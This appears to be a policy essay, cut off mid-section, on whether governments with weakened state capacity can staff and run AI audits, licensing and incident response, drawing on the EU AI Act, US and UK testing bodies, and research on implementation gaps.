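# Can governments with weakened state capacity run the AI oversight now being proposed?

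## What the proposed regimes ask governments to do

AI oversight is the work public authorities do to check, restrict or correct the companies that develop and sell artificial intelligence. Most of the law on it is recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some legislators, researchers and AI companies want to go further, with compulsory audits or government approval before release. All of these plans need a public body whose staff can read a developer's safety documents, test a model and act on what they find. Whether governments have such bodies, or could build them soon, depends on their state capacity.

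### State capacity and its erosion

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. It depends on staff, money, skills, information and legal powers, though political scientists divide it up in different ways.

In *What Is Governance?*, Fukuyama (2013) defines governance as a government's "ability to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services" and says its quality depends on capacity and autonomy. Capacity means resources and the professionalism of officials, including their education and whether they got their posts on merit. Autonomy is how much politicians let officials decide for themselves. In his view, a skilled agency should get broad instructions, while a weak one should work under tight rules because its staff can't yet be trusted with discretion.

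In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, favours compulsory transparency because, he argues, AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. If he is right, legislators have good reason to avoid detailed rules, but agencies need good staff most when they work without such rules.

Lindvall and Teorell (2017), in *State Capacity as Power*, define state capacity more narrowly, as the strength of the causal link between the policies a state adopts and the outcomes it wants from them. If two governments pass the same law for the same purpose, the one with more capacity is more likely to achieve it. They name three main resources that strengthen the link: revenue, human capital (a trained and reliable workforce) and information about whatever the state is trying to govern. They leave honesty out of the definition because how cleanly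 a state uses its power is a separate question from how much power it has.

Lindvall and Teorell's account of punishment applies rather well to AI. People who would prefer not to comply will comply anyway if the punishment would hurt them more than evading would benefit them. A very large fine would hurt a great deal, but the state can only punish evaders if it can identify them, and Lindvall and Teorell point out that coercion does not work where the outcome is hard to observe. It is hard to observe from outside whether a model's safeguards hold up under attack, or whether a company really ran the tests it described. So a regulator's ability to find things out probably matters more than the size of the fines it can threaten.

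Neither definition lists legal powers among the resources, but a regulator with good engineers and no right to demand documents depends on whatever companies choose to hand over. A government can also have a legal power without the budgeted posts or the staff to use it. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the digital omnibus. The amendment includes a promise of "adequate resources" for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The same sentence adds that this is without prejudice to the budgetary procedure, so the Office has a legal claim to enough staff, but the number of staff still depends on the ordinary budget negotiations.

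Two of Fukuyama's cautions apply to judging any of these bodies. First, capacity varies a great deal within one country. Researchers in Brazil measured it separately for more than 300 federal agencies because a national average would have hidden the excellent ones. Second, results are a poor measure of capacity because they depend on society as well as the state. Pupils' test scores, for example, depend more on family and friends than on school spending. By the same reasoning, a year without a serious AI accident is weak evidence that the regulator is capable.

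"Eroded" state capacity can mean that an agency has lost staff. It can also mean that the agency has lost expertise, which can happen without a drop in headcount if generalists replace the few people who understood the difficult part of the job. Or the staff may be as large and skilled as before, but legislators keep giving them more to do. Political scientists call this policy accumulation, the steady growth in the number of rules that administrations must apply. All three widen the implementation gap, the difference between what a law requires and what the responsible bodies do.

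The remedy for weak capacity depends on its cause. An agency with vacancies and a budget can advertise the posts. Lost expertise takes longer to rebuild, because states accumulate human capital over time and, as Lindvall and Teorell argue, cannot create good administrative institutions from scratch in a short period. An overloaded agency may need fewer duties instead of more people. Some AI oversight bodies, such as the AI Office, which dates from 2024, have to build capacity they never had.

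### Audit, licensing and incident response

An audit is a check, by someone other than the developer, of whether a model or the company behind it meets stated requirements. An evaluation, which tests what a model can do or how it behaves, is one tool of an audit, along with documents, interviews and site visits. To run an audit, a public body first needs requirements specific enough that a company could fail them. Then it has to obtain the documents and access to the model, run tests or hire somebody to run them, compare the results with the developer's claims, hear the developer's side, order a remedy, and check later whether the developer carried it out.

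This takes machine-learning engineers who can design a test and notice when a result looks too good, and security staff who can handle an unreleased model without leaking it. It also takes a lot of legal work. The omnibus sets out the procedure for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, and it gives a fair idea of the load:

- Officials can ask for information by simple request, which a company may decline, or by binding decision. A false answer risks a fine either way.
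- They can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law demands a judge's authorisation, they have to apply for it.
- Before they find a company in breach, they must send it their preliminary findings. The company may offer commitments, which the Office can make binding.
- A company that still refuses to cooperate faces penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day.
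- The company can challenge the outcome at the Court of Justice of the European Union.

Someone has to draft each of those documents well enough to hold up in court. The AI Office may appoint outside experts and auditors to help. Private firms can also take on more of the checking elsewhere, as under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026. Officials then need the skill to judge the auditors' work.

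Under licensing, nobody may train, release or use a model until an authority has approved it. The authority has to decide which models need a licence, publish what an applicant must show, examine the evidence, decide by a deadline, attach conditions, notice when a changed model needs a fresh decision, and withdraw the licence if the holder breaks its terms. This takes much the same technical skills as an audit, but the authority must also be willing to name the level of risk that is too high and defend a refusal. It also faces more time pressure, because the product stays off the market until the authority decides, and the company will complain to ministers about delays. When an audit runs late, the product stays on the market unchecked.

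EU product law already contains something close to this for certain uses of AI. The AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including those for sensitive areas such as education or critical infrastructure. A few of these cannot be sold without a certificate from a notified body, a private or public organisation that a state has authorised to certify products. Under the EU's amendments, the AI Office is responsible for these checks on the systems it supervises, but the Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies, which the applicant pays directly. The AI Office does not supervise AI in regulated products such as medical devices or toys, so its responsibility for these checks seems to cover mainly biometric systems such as face recognition. A developer does not have to go through such a check to release a general-purpose model.

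Incident response means receiving reports of harm or near-harm, ranking them, investigating, limiting the damage and warning others. Incidents can't be scheduled the way audits can, so the public body needs staff on duty with enough free time to respond. They have to tell serious reports from trivial ones and reconstruct what a model did from its logs. They also need working contacts with cybersecurity agencies, the police, hospitals and foreign counterparts, and the authority to have a product withdrawn quickly.

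The EU's reporting lines are fairly long. A company whose high-risk system falls under the AI Office must report serious incidents there, and the Office must promptly pass the information to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces EU product rules) in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. If a national authority suspects such a company of breaking the AI Act, it has to ask the AI Office to look into it. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, which is a long time if the system is already hurting people.

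### Powers in the four jurisdictions

As of early December 2026, the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Germany have no general licensing requirement for frontier models, so developers there don't need any authority's approval before training or releasing one.

The EU comes closest to having strong powers over models after release. Providers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one, which gives officials warning but no veto. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model for evaluations, and order a provider to reduce risks. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission says it can have a model restricted, withdrawn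 or recalled. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it talks with providers about how they assess and reduce risks, and intends to use its formal powers where these talks are not enough.

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois rely on transparency, published safety frameworks (a company's own account of how it will manage severe risks) and incident reporting. California's law also requires annual framework updates and quarterly summaries to regulators, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* A government needs less capacity to run such a law than an audit regime, but state officials must still read the summaries and recognize worrying ones.

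CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that the federal government has actively opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. Its testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST and tests models that developers agree to submit. Several plans for federal regulation appeared within days of each other in June 2026, including a draft Great American AI Act from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and a blueprint from OpenAI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the blueprint would write the state laws into federal law, then stop the states from making their own, and strengthen CAISI. This would give CAISI, a small body, much of the oversight work.

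The United Kingdom has an AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models but has no power to regulate. Existing regulators apply their own laws to AI in their fields.

| Jurisdiction | Responsible bodies | What they may do to a developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | CAISI, within NIST | Test models that developers agree to submit | Voluntary; binding rules only proposed |
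| United States, states | Authorities in California, New York and Illinois | Require published safety frameworks and incident reports | Binding |
| European Union | AI Office, for general-purpose models and some AI systems | Demand information and model access, order risk measures, fine, restrict, withdraw or recall | Binding; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| United Kingdom | AISI; existing sector regulators | AISI: test models, with no regulatory power. Sector regulators: use the powers they already have | Voluntary testing; binding sector law |
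| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency); financial, product-safety and state authorities | Inspect documents, data sets and source code of AI systems, order corrections, fine; no power over general-purpose models | Binding since 29 July 2026; most high-risk duties follow from December 2027 |

### How the AI Act divides the work

The EU AI Act sets different rules for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT‑5, and for the systems built with them, such as chatbots or programs that rank job applicants. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, describes the enforcement as hybrid. The Commission alone enforces the rules for models, through its AI Office, including extra duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's nearest legal category to a frontier model. Member states enforce most of the rules for systems.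 Each state names at least one notifying authority, which authorises the notified bodies, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on sale. Market surveillance authorities may examine a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, require corrections and impose penalties (European Commission, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*).

The omnibus shifted some oversight from national authorities to the EU's AI Office. The office now also has sole charge of AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, and of those inside the very largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, AI in regulated products, and some police and banking systems.

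Under Germany's implementing statute, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the responsible authority depends on the AI system. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own models, so the AI Office oversees it. If a Munich software firm builds a staff-management tool on one of those models, the Bundesnetzagentur oversees the tool. BaFin, the financial supervisor, oversees a bank's loan-assessment system, and a state's own authority oversees a system that one of its ministries uses. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* calls the Bundesnetzagentur's competence residual, since the agency takes whatever no more specific authority covers. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) is also Germany's contact point for other European authorities and its central office for complaints, many of which it will have to pass on to other authorities.

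Most of the national authorities' work has yet to start. The omnibus postponed the obligations for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states being late in setting up their authorities, so missing capacity has already changed the timetable once. The delay does not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the amendments were still under negotiation. National authorities already share the enforcement of the bans on certain practices and of the rules on labelling AI content. Effective enforcement depends partly on governments giving them adequate resources, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency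 requirements* (2026).

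## Four answers to the question, and where they part

Few people in this debate think governments could do all of that work today. They disagree about why, and therefore about the remedy. Some want a new agency, some want more money for existing bodies, some would license private organisations to do the checking, and some would pass fewer rules and pass them later. The camps overlap, and some members have conceded quite a lot to one another.

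### A new agency with a law of its own

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the US government builds up "regulatory debt" whenever it applies a law written for another purpose or industry to a new technology instead of passing a suitable one. They adapt the term from "technical debt," which programmers build up when they take shortcuts to ship software on deadline. Each later feature then takes more work to add, until the team has to stop and rebuild the foundations.

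Their best example is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. So the government can stop a model quickly. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules.

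Ramzanali and Lenhart don't think a law covering only a few frontier companies would be enough. Developers train models on data from the web and data brokers, run them in the cloud, and reach customers through search engines, browsers and app stores. Congress never dealt with the problems in those markets either. Ramzanali and Lenhart want one expert agency to enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect people's data.

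Regulatory debt in this sense is mainly a shortage of suitable laws. The claim about capacity is clearer in the Roosevelt Institute's *The Race to Regulate New Tech* (2026), an interview with Ramzanali, a former deputy director of the White House science office. He says that the ability to regulate companies and the skills of the people who enforce the rules have both atrophied. If he is right, a good AI law enforced by the present agencies would give weakened staff one more duty. An agency with its own statute could at least recruit for the job from the start.

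*AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary in Federal News Network, offers a similar diagnosis and recommends starting to rebuild the government's expertise now. *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (2025), a paper from Georgetown, goes further into procedure. It would replace parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules, so that regulators could revise rules in quick rounds. Regulators could also run trial regimes of closer supervision and require certificates or licences before digital products go on sale. Because all of this takes more skilled officials, the paper calls for resources as well as powers.

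Many people want binding rules without saying who would administer them. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for compulsory independent audits and mandatory safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. They did not name an agency to do this work or request staff for it.

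Setting up an agency is a large administrative task. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group, legislators would have to define the agency's jurisdiction and would probably have to move projects out of existing agencies or arrange for those agencies to cooperate. The Federal Trade Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, for example, have already explained how some of their rules apply to AI. A new agency would also need the same engineers that existing agencies struggle to attract, and a new law would do little to make hiring them easier.

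### More money for the bodies that exist

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, blames a lack of preparation for how the US government responded when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in 2026. Both models were much better than their predecessors at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. Officials had had more than a year of warning, but the White House set up a task force in haste, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs into an impromptu meeting. Weeks after the release, the agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Mythos.

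IFP thinks the government already has a suitable body in CAISI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes most of the work: bring experts into government, develop evaluations and standards, monitor new models and share the findings. IFP estimated the cost of each task after talking to evaluation organisations and comparing staffing at the UK's AISI. It concluded that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year, compared with about $15 million now. Some of the money could come from existing Commerce Department funds, without waiting for Congress.

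This request is modest compared with a new agency, which is much of its appeal, but it is also narrower. IFP wants the government to know what AI models can do, and its estimate covers testing, monitoring and standards work. Inspections, hearings and appeals, which make up much of an audit or licensing regime, would cost extra. CAISI would also still need companies' agreement to test their unreleased models.

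In Europe the legal powers exist, so the argument for funding is more direct. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission in an open letter to raise the number to 160 by 2030. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report on the letter, enforcement with 36 people will be selective and driven by complaints, whereas even half the requested number would make systematic checks possible.

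The number of posts is only part of the problem. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, calls talent "the number one bottleneck" for the AI Office in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces*. The Office has to judge whether general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and the experts who can do so are in highly competitive fields.

Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, would start with Congress by restoring its technical think tank, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it lost in 1995 under Newt Gingrich. This could also help the agencies, since legislators who understand a technology are more likely to write rules that officials can apply.

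More money would not settle who directs an oversight agency. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House. In Fukuyama's terms, such an agency could gain capacity while losing autonomy.

The economist Broughel (2026) makes a more general objection in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*. He expects that agencies using AI to get more done will produce better-looking justifications instead of better decisions if their incentives stay the same. He wants reforms that hold agencies accountable for outcomes. The argument extends fairly easily to larger budgets, since a bigger testing centre could write longer reports in support of whatever its superiors had already decided. Nick Caputo, the law professor whose optimism Broughel was answering,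 agrees that agencies need incentives to use AI in the right ways.

### Licensed private checkers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark doubt that recruiting experts into government will ever be enough. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies any such scheme would regulate.

They see two opposing problems. Legislatures and agencies turn public demands, such as safe AI, into technical requirements slowly and badly. Governments therefore leave the details to industry standards bodies, so private engineers end up deciding questions of value that voters ought to settle, such as how much discrimination or risk to tolerate.

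Under their proposal, the government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch. Since every regulator has to meet the government's outcome to keep its licence, the regulators should compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency. The government keeps measuring results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

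Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. A government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A panel of experts would license the companies whose tests justify high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make dangerous toxins. At first the panel would have to judge case by case what counts as high confidence, sharpening its criteria as it learned from the applicants.

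They want a market mainly because checking AI will take tools nobody has built yet. Even if governments hired top engineers, they argue, public bodies would not take the financial risks needed to invent those tools. Investors might take those risks if the law guaranteed them customers. Officials would also have fewer organisations to watch, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand AI companies.

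That arithmetic is much less favorable for frontier models, because few companies make them. Hadfield and Clark admit that a competitive market of regulators will be hard to sustain where only two or three companies develop a type of AI. They also admit that governments would still need robust funding, more technical experts of their own and the will to discipline private regulators, and they cite the grossly underfunded federal oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes as a warning. So their scheme would let governments oversee AI with less state capacity, possibly much less, but a government with hardly any could not run it.

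Legislators have begun to take up one version of the idea, independent verification organisations. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman explain how it could work without compulsion. Under a bill in Ohio, courts would presume that a developer that submits to verification had taken reasonable care, and the person suing would have to rebut that presumption. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model. He and Hadfield would have the government set minimum standards that bind everyone, make liability rules, and license the verifiers or revoke their licences. They also argue that a government that lacks the capacity to regulate could make access to its market depend on verification by an organisation that a trusted foreign government has licensed.

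Some states are already moving in this direction. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will soon designate and oversee verification organisations, as Ramzanali and Lenhart report.

The obvious worry is in the title of AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The article counts Dean Ball, who calls his version "private governance", among the idea's supporters, alongside Hadfield and Fathom. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a risk. But Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers can't price the risk until the government has made clear who is liable for what.

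Both sides cite FINRA, the self-regulatory body that oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an equivalent for AI in summer 2026. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA functions only because it rests on nearly a century of securities law and because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees and approves its work. They also quote the advocacy group Better Markets, which finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. Hadfield and Freedman consider the same arrangement a successful use of private expertise under public supervision. Neither pair thinks private checkers can work without a competent agency behind them, but they disagree about how much that agency can delegate.

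### Fewer rules, or later ones

The International Center for Law & Economics recommended "strategic forbearance" in comments to the White House science office. It argues that because nobody knows how AI will develop, governments should apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety, and gather evidence before they write new mandates. Some costs of regulation are irreversible, so there is some value in waiting and keeping the option to regulate later with better information.

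ICLE's reason is uncertainty about AI. John Bailey prefers transparency to detailed rules for a similar reason, the speed at which AI changes. Neither argues from weak administration. The EU's legislators came closer to doing so when they postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, partly because member states were late in setting up their authorities. The case for postponing them is fairly good. Careful companies still spend money complying with a rule that officials can't administer, while careless ones ignore it. Every extra rule also takes up more of the same officials' time. The technical standards were late too, and without them companies would have had trouble finding out what the law required.

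European civil society groups, by contrast, campaigned against delaying and reopening the Act. More recently, in Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, they called on lawmakers to safeguard it.

Forbearance takes more capacity than it seems to. Somebody has to gather the evidence ICLE wants, most naturally a body like CAISI with enough people to test models. Enforcing old statutes also takes investigators who can tell when a hiring program has discriminated. Applying general laws to a new technology is more or less what Ramzanali and Lenhart mean by regulatory debt, whereas ICLE sees it as an advantage that those laws don't depend on any particular technology. Who is right depends a lot on whether agencies that enforce the old laws catch the harms AI causes.

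### Where the answers part

The underlying disagreement is about whether weak agencies cause rules to fail. IFP and the think tanks behind the European letter assume that they do, while Broughel puts more weight on incentives. Rules can also fail because legislators wrote them badly or because companies fought them in court. If well-staffed regulators in comparable fields enforced no better than thinly staffed ones, that would count against proposals for a bigger budget or a new agency. The capacity argument for postponing rules depends on the same link, so it would be weaker if understaffed agencies got decent compliance with complicated rules.

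People also dispute whether the responsible bodies are short of staff. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employs more than 140 people. Over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The critics' figure of 36 covers only the unit that evaluates models, so both numbers can be correct, but neither gives the number of vacancies. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission still faced criticism at home over the resourcing of enforcement in October.

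The number of staff alone doesn't show whether the AI Office has enough people. Thirty-six capable people might be enough to check a handful of frontier developers, but far too few if they also have to handle complaints and draft decisions for court. If the office finished its evaluations and answered complaints on time with its current staff, those who call it understaffed would have to revise their view. The Commission would have to revise its own view if its new powers went unused for lack of people.

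The answers also differ on which jobs governments can hand to others. Testing a model is the easiest to contract out, and Hadfield and Clark chose it for their detailed example. They would also let private regulators impose requirements and collect fines. Incident response already relies on private reports. IFP describes a planned centre that would collect reports of AI-enabled attacks from banks and utilities and warn the rest, and wants CAISI to have the staff to help set it up. The case for delegation would be weaker if private checkers approved models with faults that public testers would have caught, or if supervising the checkers took nearly as many government engineers as doing the tests. Supporters of public testing would have to reconsider if government institutes, even with good staff and money, kept missing what outside testers found.

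Finally, nobody knows whether governments can build capacity in time. Optimists can point to the UK's AISI, which started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and avoided much of the usual civil service bureaucracy. In Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, likened such bodies to start-ups within government. The same report found that at least two people had left the AI Office for AISI, so when one government builds capacity, it may partly reduce another's.

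If other governments can't copy AISI, or if such bodies lose experts as fast as they hire them, extra funding will not help soon enough, and delegation looks better because private firms can usually pay more. A new agency would look worse still if it took years to open while an existing office could have expanded in months. If evidence showed that governments can build a competent body within a year or two, Hadfield and Clark would have to soften their doubts about the public sector, and legislators would have less excuse for postponing rules because their authorities aren't ready. Legislators would also have to justify the postponement if the new deadlines arrived and the authorities were no better prepared.

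## Do rules fail when agencies are weak?

People who want bigger budgets, a new agency or later deadlines for AI rules all assume that weak agencies make rules fail. The research mostly supports this, though less firmly than they tend to suggest. Agencies that lack staff often have vague instructions and superiors with other priorities too, and few studies separate these causes.

### Federal AI rules, checked line by line

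The closest evidence comes from rules the US government made for its own agencies. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked how fully those agencies had carried out a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They broke the texts into 45 requirements and searched public sources in October and November 2022 for evidence that each had been met. Where a requirement was vague, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

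Lawrence and colleagues could confirm that agencies had met about 27% of the requirements and missed the deadline for another 16%. For 58%, they couldn't tell either way. The paper's summary table reverses the 27% and 16% figures, apparently because its column headings were swapped. The better-known summary, "fewer than 40 percent", is accurate but less precise.

The 58% is weak evidence of failure by itself. Many requirements told agencies to consider or prioritise something, which they can do without publishing anything, so that share probably includes both compliance and neglect. Two of the requirements give much better evidence because they obliged agencies to publish something.

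One federal directive required agencies with regulatory powers to publish a plan setting out their legal authority over AI and any rules they were considering. Lawrence and colleagues judged that it covered 41 agencies. Five had published a plan by November 2022, eighteen months after the deadline. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan, while the health department listed 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulatory actions. Most of these agencies hadn't publicly set out their powers over AI, which matters for proposals to regulate AI through existing agencies and laws.

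The other requirement was that nearly all civilian agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Of 220 agencies, 168 (76%) had not done so. Some of them may have had nothing to list, and the order left unclear whether they had to report that. Lawrence and colleagues therefore looked separately at 49 agencies that an earlier survey had found using AI, and 23 of those (47%) had no inventory. The often-quoted "nearly half" refers to these 49 agencies. Published inventories also had gaps. Customs and Border Protection has a public website about its facial recognition system for travellers, but its parent department's inventory left the system out.

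Of the 125 agencies with more than 400 employees, 47 had published their AI uses, compared with only five of the 95 smaller ones. This fits a capacity explanation, although small agencies are also less likely to use AI. The bigger weakness in the evidence is that Lawrence and colleagues didn't measure any agency's capacity. They found poor compliance and inferred that a shortage of expertise, leadership and staff was the most likely cause, without comparing the budgets or vacancies of agencies that did and didn't comply. They accept that there are other possible causes. For example, officials may have doubted that an order signed by a departing president would last.

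The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had better access because it could question officials and examine their data. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty had produced inventories of their AI uses and reported about 1,200 current and planned uses in total. But only five of the 20 inventories had complete information, and only ten of the 23 agencies had met all the requirements that applied to them.

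Some gaps remained in 2026. The Small Business Administration published its first AI inventory that March, although it had used machine learning against loan fraud since at least 2021, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. GAO found that more than a quarter of the entries in the IRS's inventory lacked information on how the tool would benefit the agency. The inventory also omitted AI tools that the IRS had contracted for to help build criminal cases. The IRS's inspector general later criticised the agency's records of data checks on high-impact models, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026).

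In one sign of progress, GAO found in February 2026 that Homeland Security's AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), though the entries include little information about how well its immigration enforcement tools perform. The oversight task is also growing, with agencies reporting about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, 70% more than the year before.

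Agencies struggle to list their own software, which is a bad sign because auditing a frontier developer is far harder. But the list is paperwork with hardly any penalty for neglect, so an agency that neglects it might still inspect companies well.

### Why a weak agency may stop trying

Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, explain how low capacity could lead officials to ignore a law they are able to follow at least partly. Their argument is a formal model without data. A politician writes a law, and an official who would prefer a somewhat different policy carries it out. The steps are roughly these:

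1. The politician decides how much room the law leaves. Officials know more about the subject, so more room lets them use their knowledge, but it also lets them follow their own preferences.
2. The official chooses what to aim for. In a capable agency the result lands close to the aim. In a weak one it may land a long way off.
3. If the result falls outside the law, a court or another supervisor may punish the official.
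4. The official can lower that risk by aiming further inside the law, which means moving further from the policy she prefers. She does so only if the lower risk is worth it.

An invented example shows why capacity matters at the last step. Suppose the law permits any result up to 50 on some scale and the official would like 60. She loses one unit for each point she aims below 60, and 15 units if she breaks the law. If her results always land within 2 points of her aim, she can be sure of complying by aiming at 48. She complies because she loses only 12 units by doing so.

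Now suppose her results are equally likely to land anywhere within 20 points of her aim. To be sure of complying, she has to aim at 30, and so loses 30 units. If she ignores the law and aims at 60, she will comply a quarter of the time by luck, so her expected punishment is 11.25. She is better off ignoring the law, even though her preferences and the penalty haven't changed.

Low capacity also reduces what a politician gains by delegating, because a weak agency often can't turn its officials' knowledge into good results. A stricter law doesn't help much either, because officials in such an agency can stop responding to its limits. Huber and McCarty conclude that the standard principles of delegation, such as giving more freedom to officials who share the politician's aims, no longer hold when capacity is low. This is a problem for Fukuyama's advice to put weak agencies under tight rules,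 since the weakest may not follow them.

In Huber and McCarty's model, politicians in such a system also have little incentive to reform either the bureaucracy or the courts. One reason may be that neither reform works alone. In the same example, the official complies only if the punishment doubles from 15 to 30 and the agency improves enough to reduce the scatter in results from 20 points to 12. A politician who makes only one of these changes gets no more compliance.

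The model shows that this could happen but not how often it does. Huber and McCarty wrote about political systems where capacity is generally low, and a small, overstretched office within a capable government may behave differently. The logic applies most easily to a regulator that expects courts to overturn badly prepared decisions, which might well lead it to issue very few.

### More policies than administrations can handle

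Policy accumulation can overload an agency even if it has lost no staff. Political scientists Christoph Knill, Yves Steinebach, Xavier Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues have studied this in wealthy democracies, mostly in social and environmental policy. In *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities*, Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues compared the number of policies awaiting implementation with the administrative capacity available for them in 21 OECD countries over more than 40 years. They call the difference the "burden-capacity gap".

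Some researchers argue that democracies adopt more policies than they can implement effectively, but that some countries do much better than others. The gap is smaller where the people who write policy also help implement it, and where implementers can easily get their concerns heard while it is being written. A ministry that has to deal with the consequences of a new duty presumably thinks harder before creating one. So part of the remedy may be to change how governments make rules, as well as to increase budgets.

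The same group found in *Bureaucratic Overburdening in Advanced Democracies* that overload is a general trend whose extent depends on the institutions within which politicians work. Their most relevant study on whether weak agencies make rules fail is *Policy growth, implementation capacities, and the effect on policy performance* (Fernandez-i-Marin, Hinterleitner and colleagues, 2024), which linked policy performance to the gap between the number of policies and the capacity to implement them.

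Research on front-line officials suggests a plausible way for rules to fail when agencies are weak. Overloaded officials usually keep working but put some tasks first, often the easy cases. An overloaded AI regulator would probably check whether a company had filed its safety framework rather than whether the framework was accurate, which takes much longer to check. Its enforcement statistics could still look good.

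These studies measure capacity, which Lawrence and colleagues did not. They also compare many countries over a long time, so one scandal or badly written law can't drive the results. But a government that cares little about the environment may both understaff its environmental agencies and get poor environmental results, so a link between staffing and results may partly reflect its priorities. A count of policies also treats easy and difficult ones much alike. Fernández-i-Marín, Hinterleitner and colleagues point out in *Do Governments Put Their Money Where Their Mouth Is* that there is little research on what leads governments to pay for the staff a new policy requires.

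### A drug regulator in a hurry

Drug approval is closer to licensing AI models, because officials must judge a complicated product before it goes on sale. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees in return for faster reviews. The FDA had to review nine in ten applications within six months for priority drugs and within twelve months, later ten, for standard ones. If it missed these targets, it risked losing money that paid for its staff.

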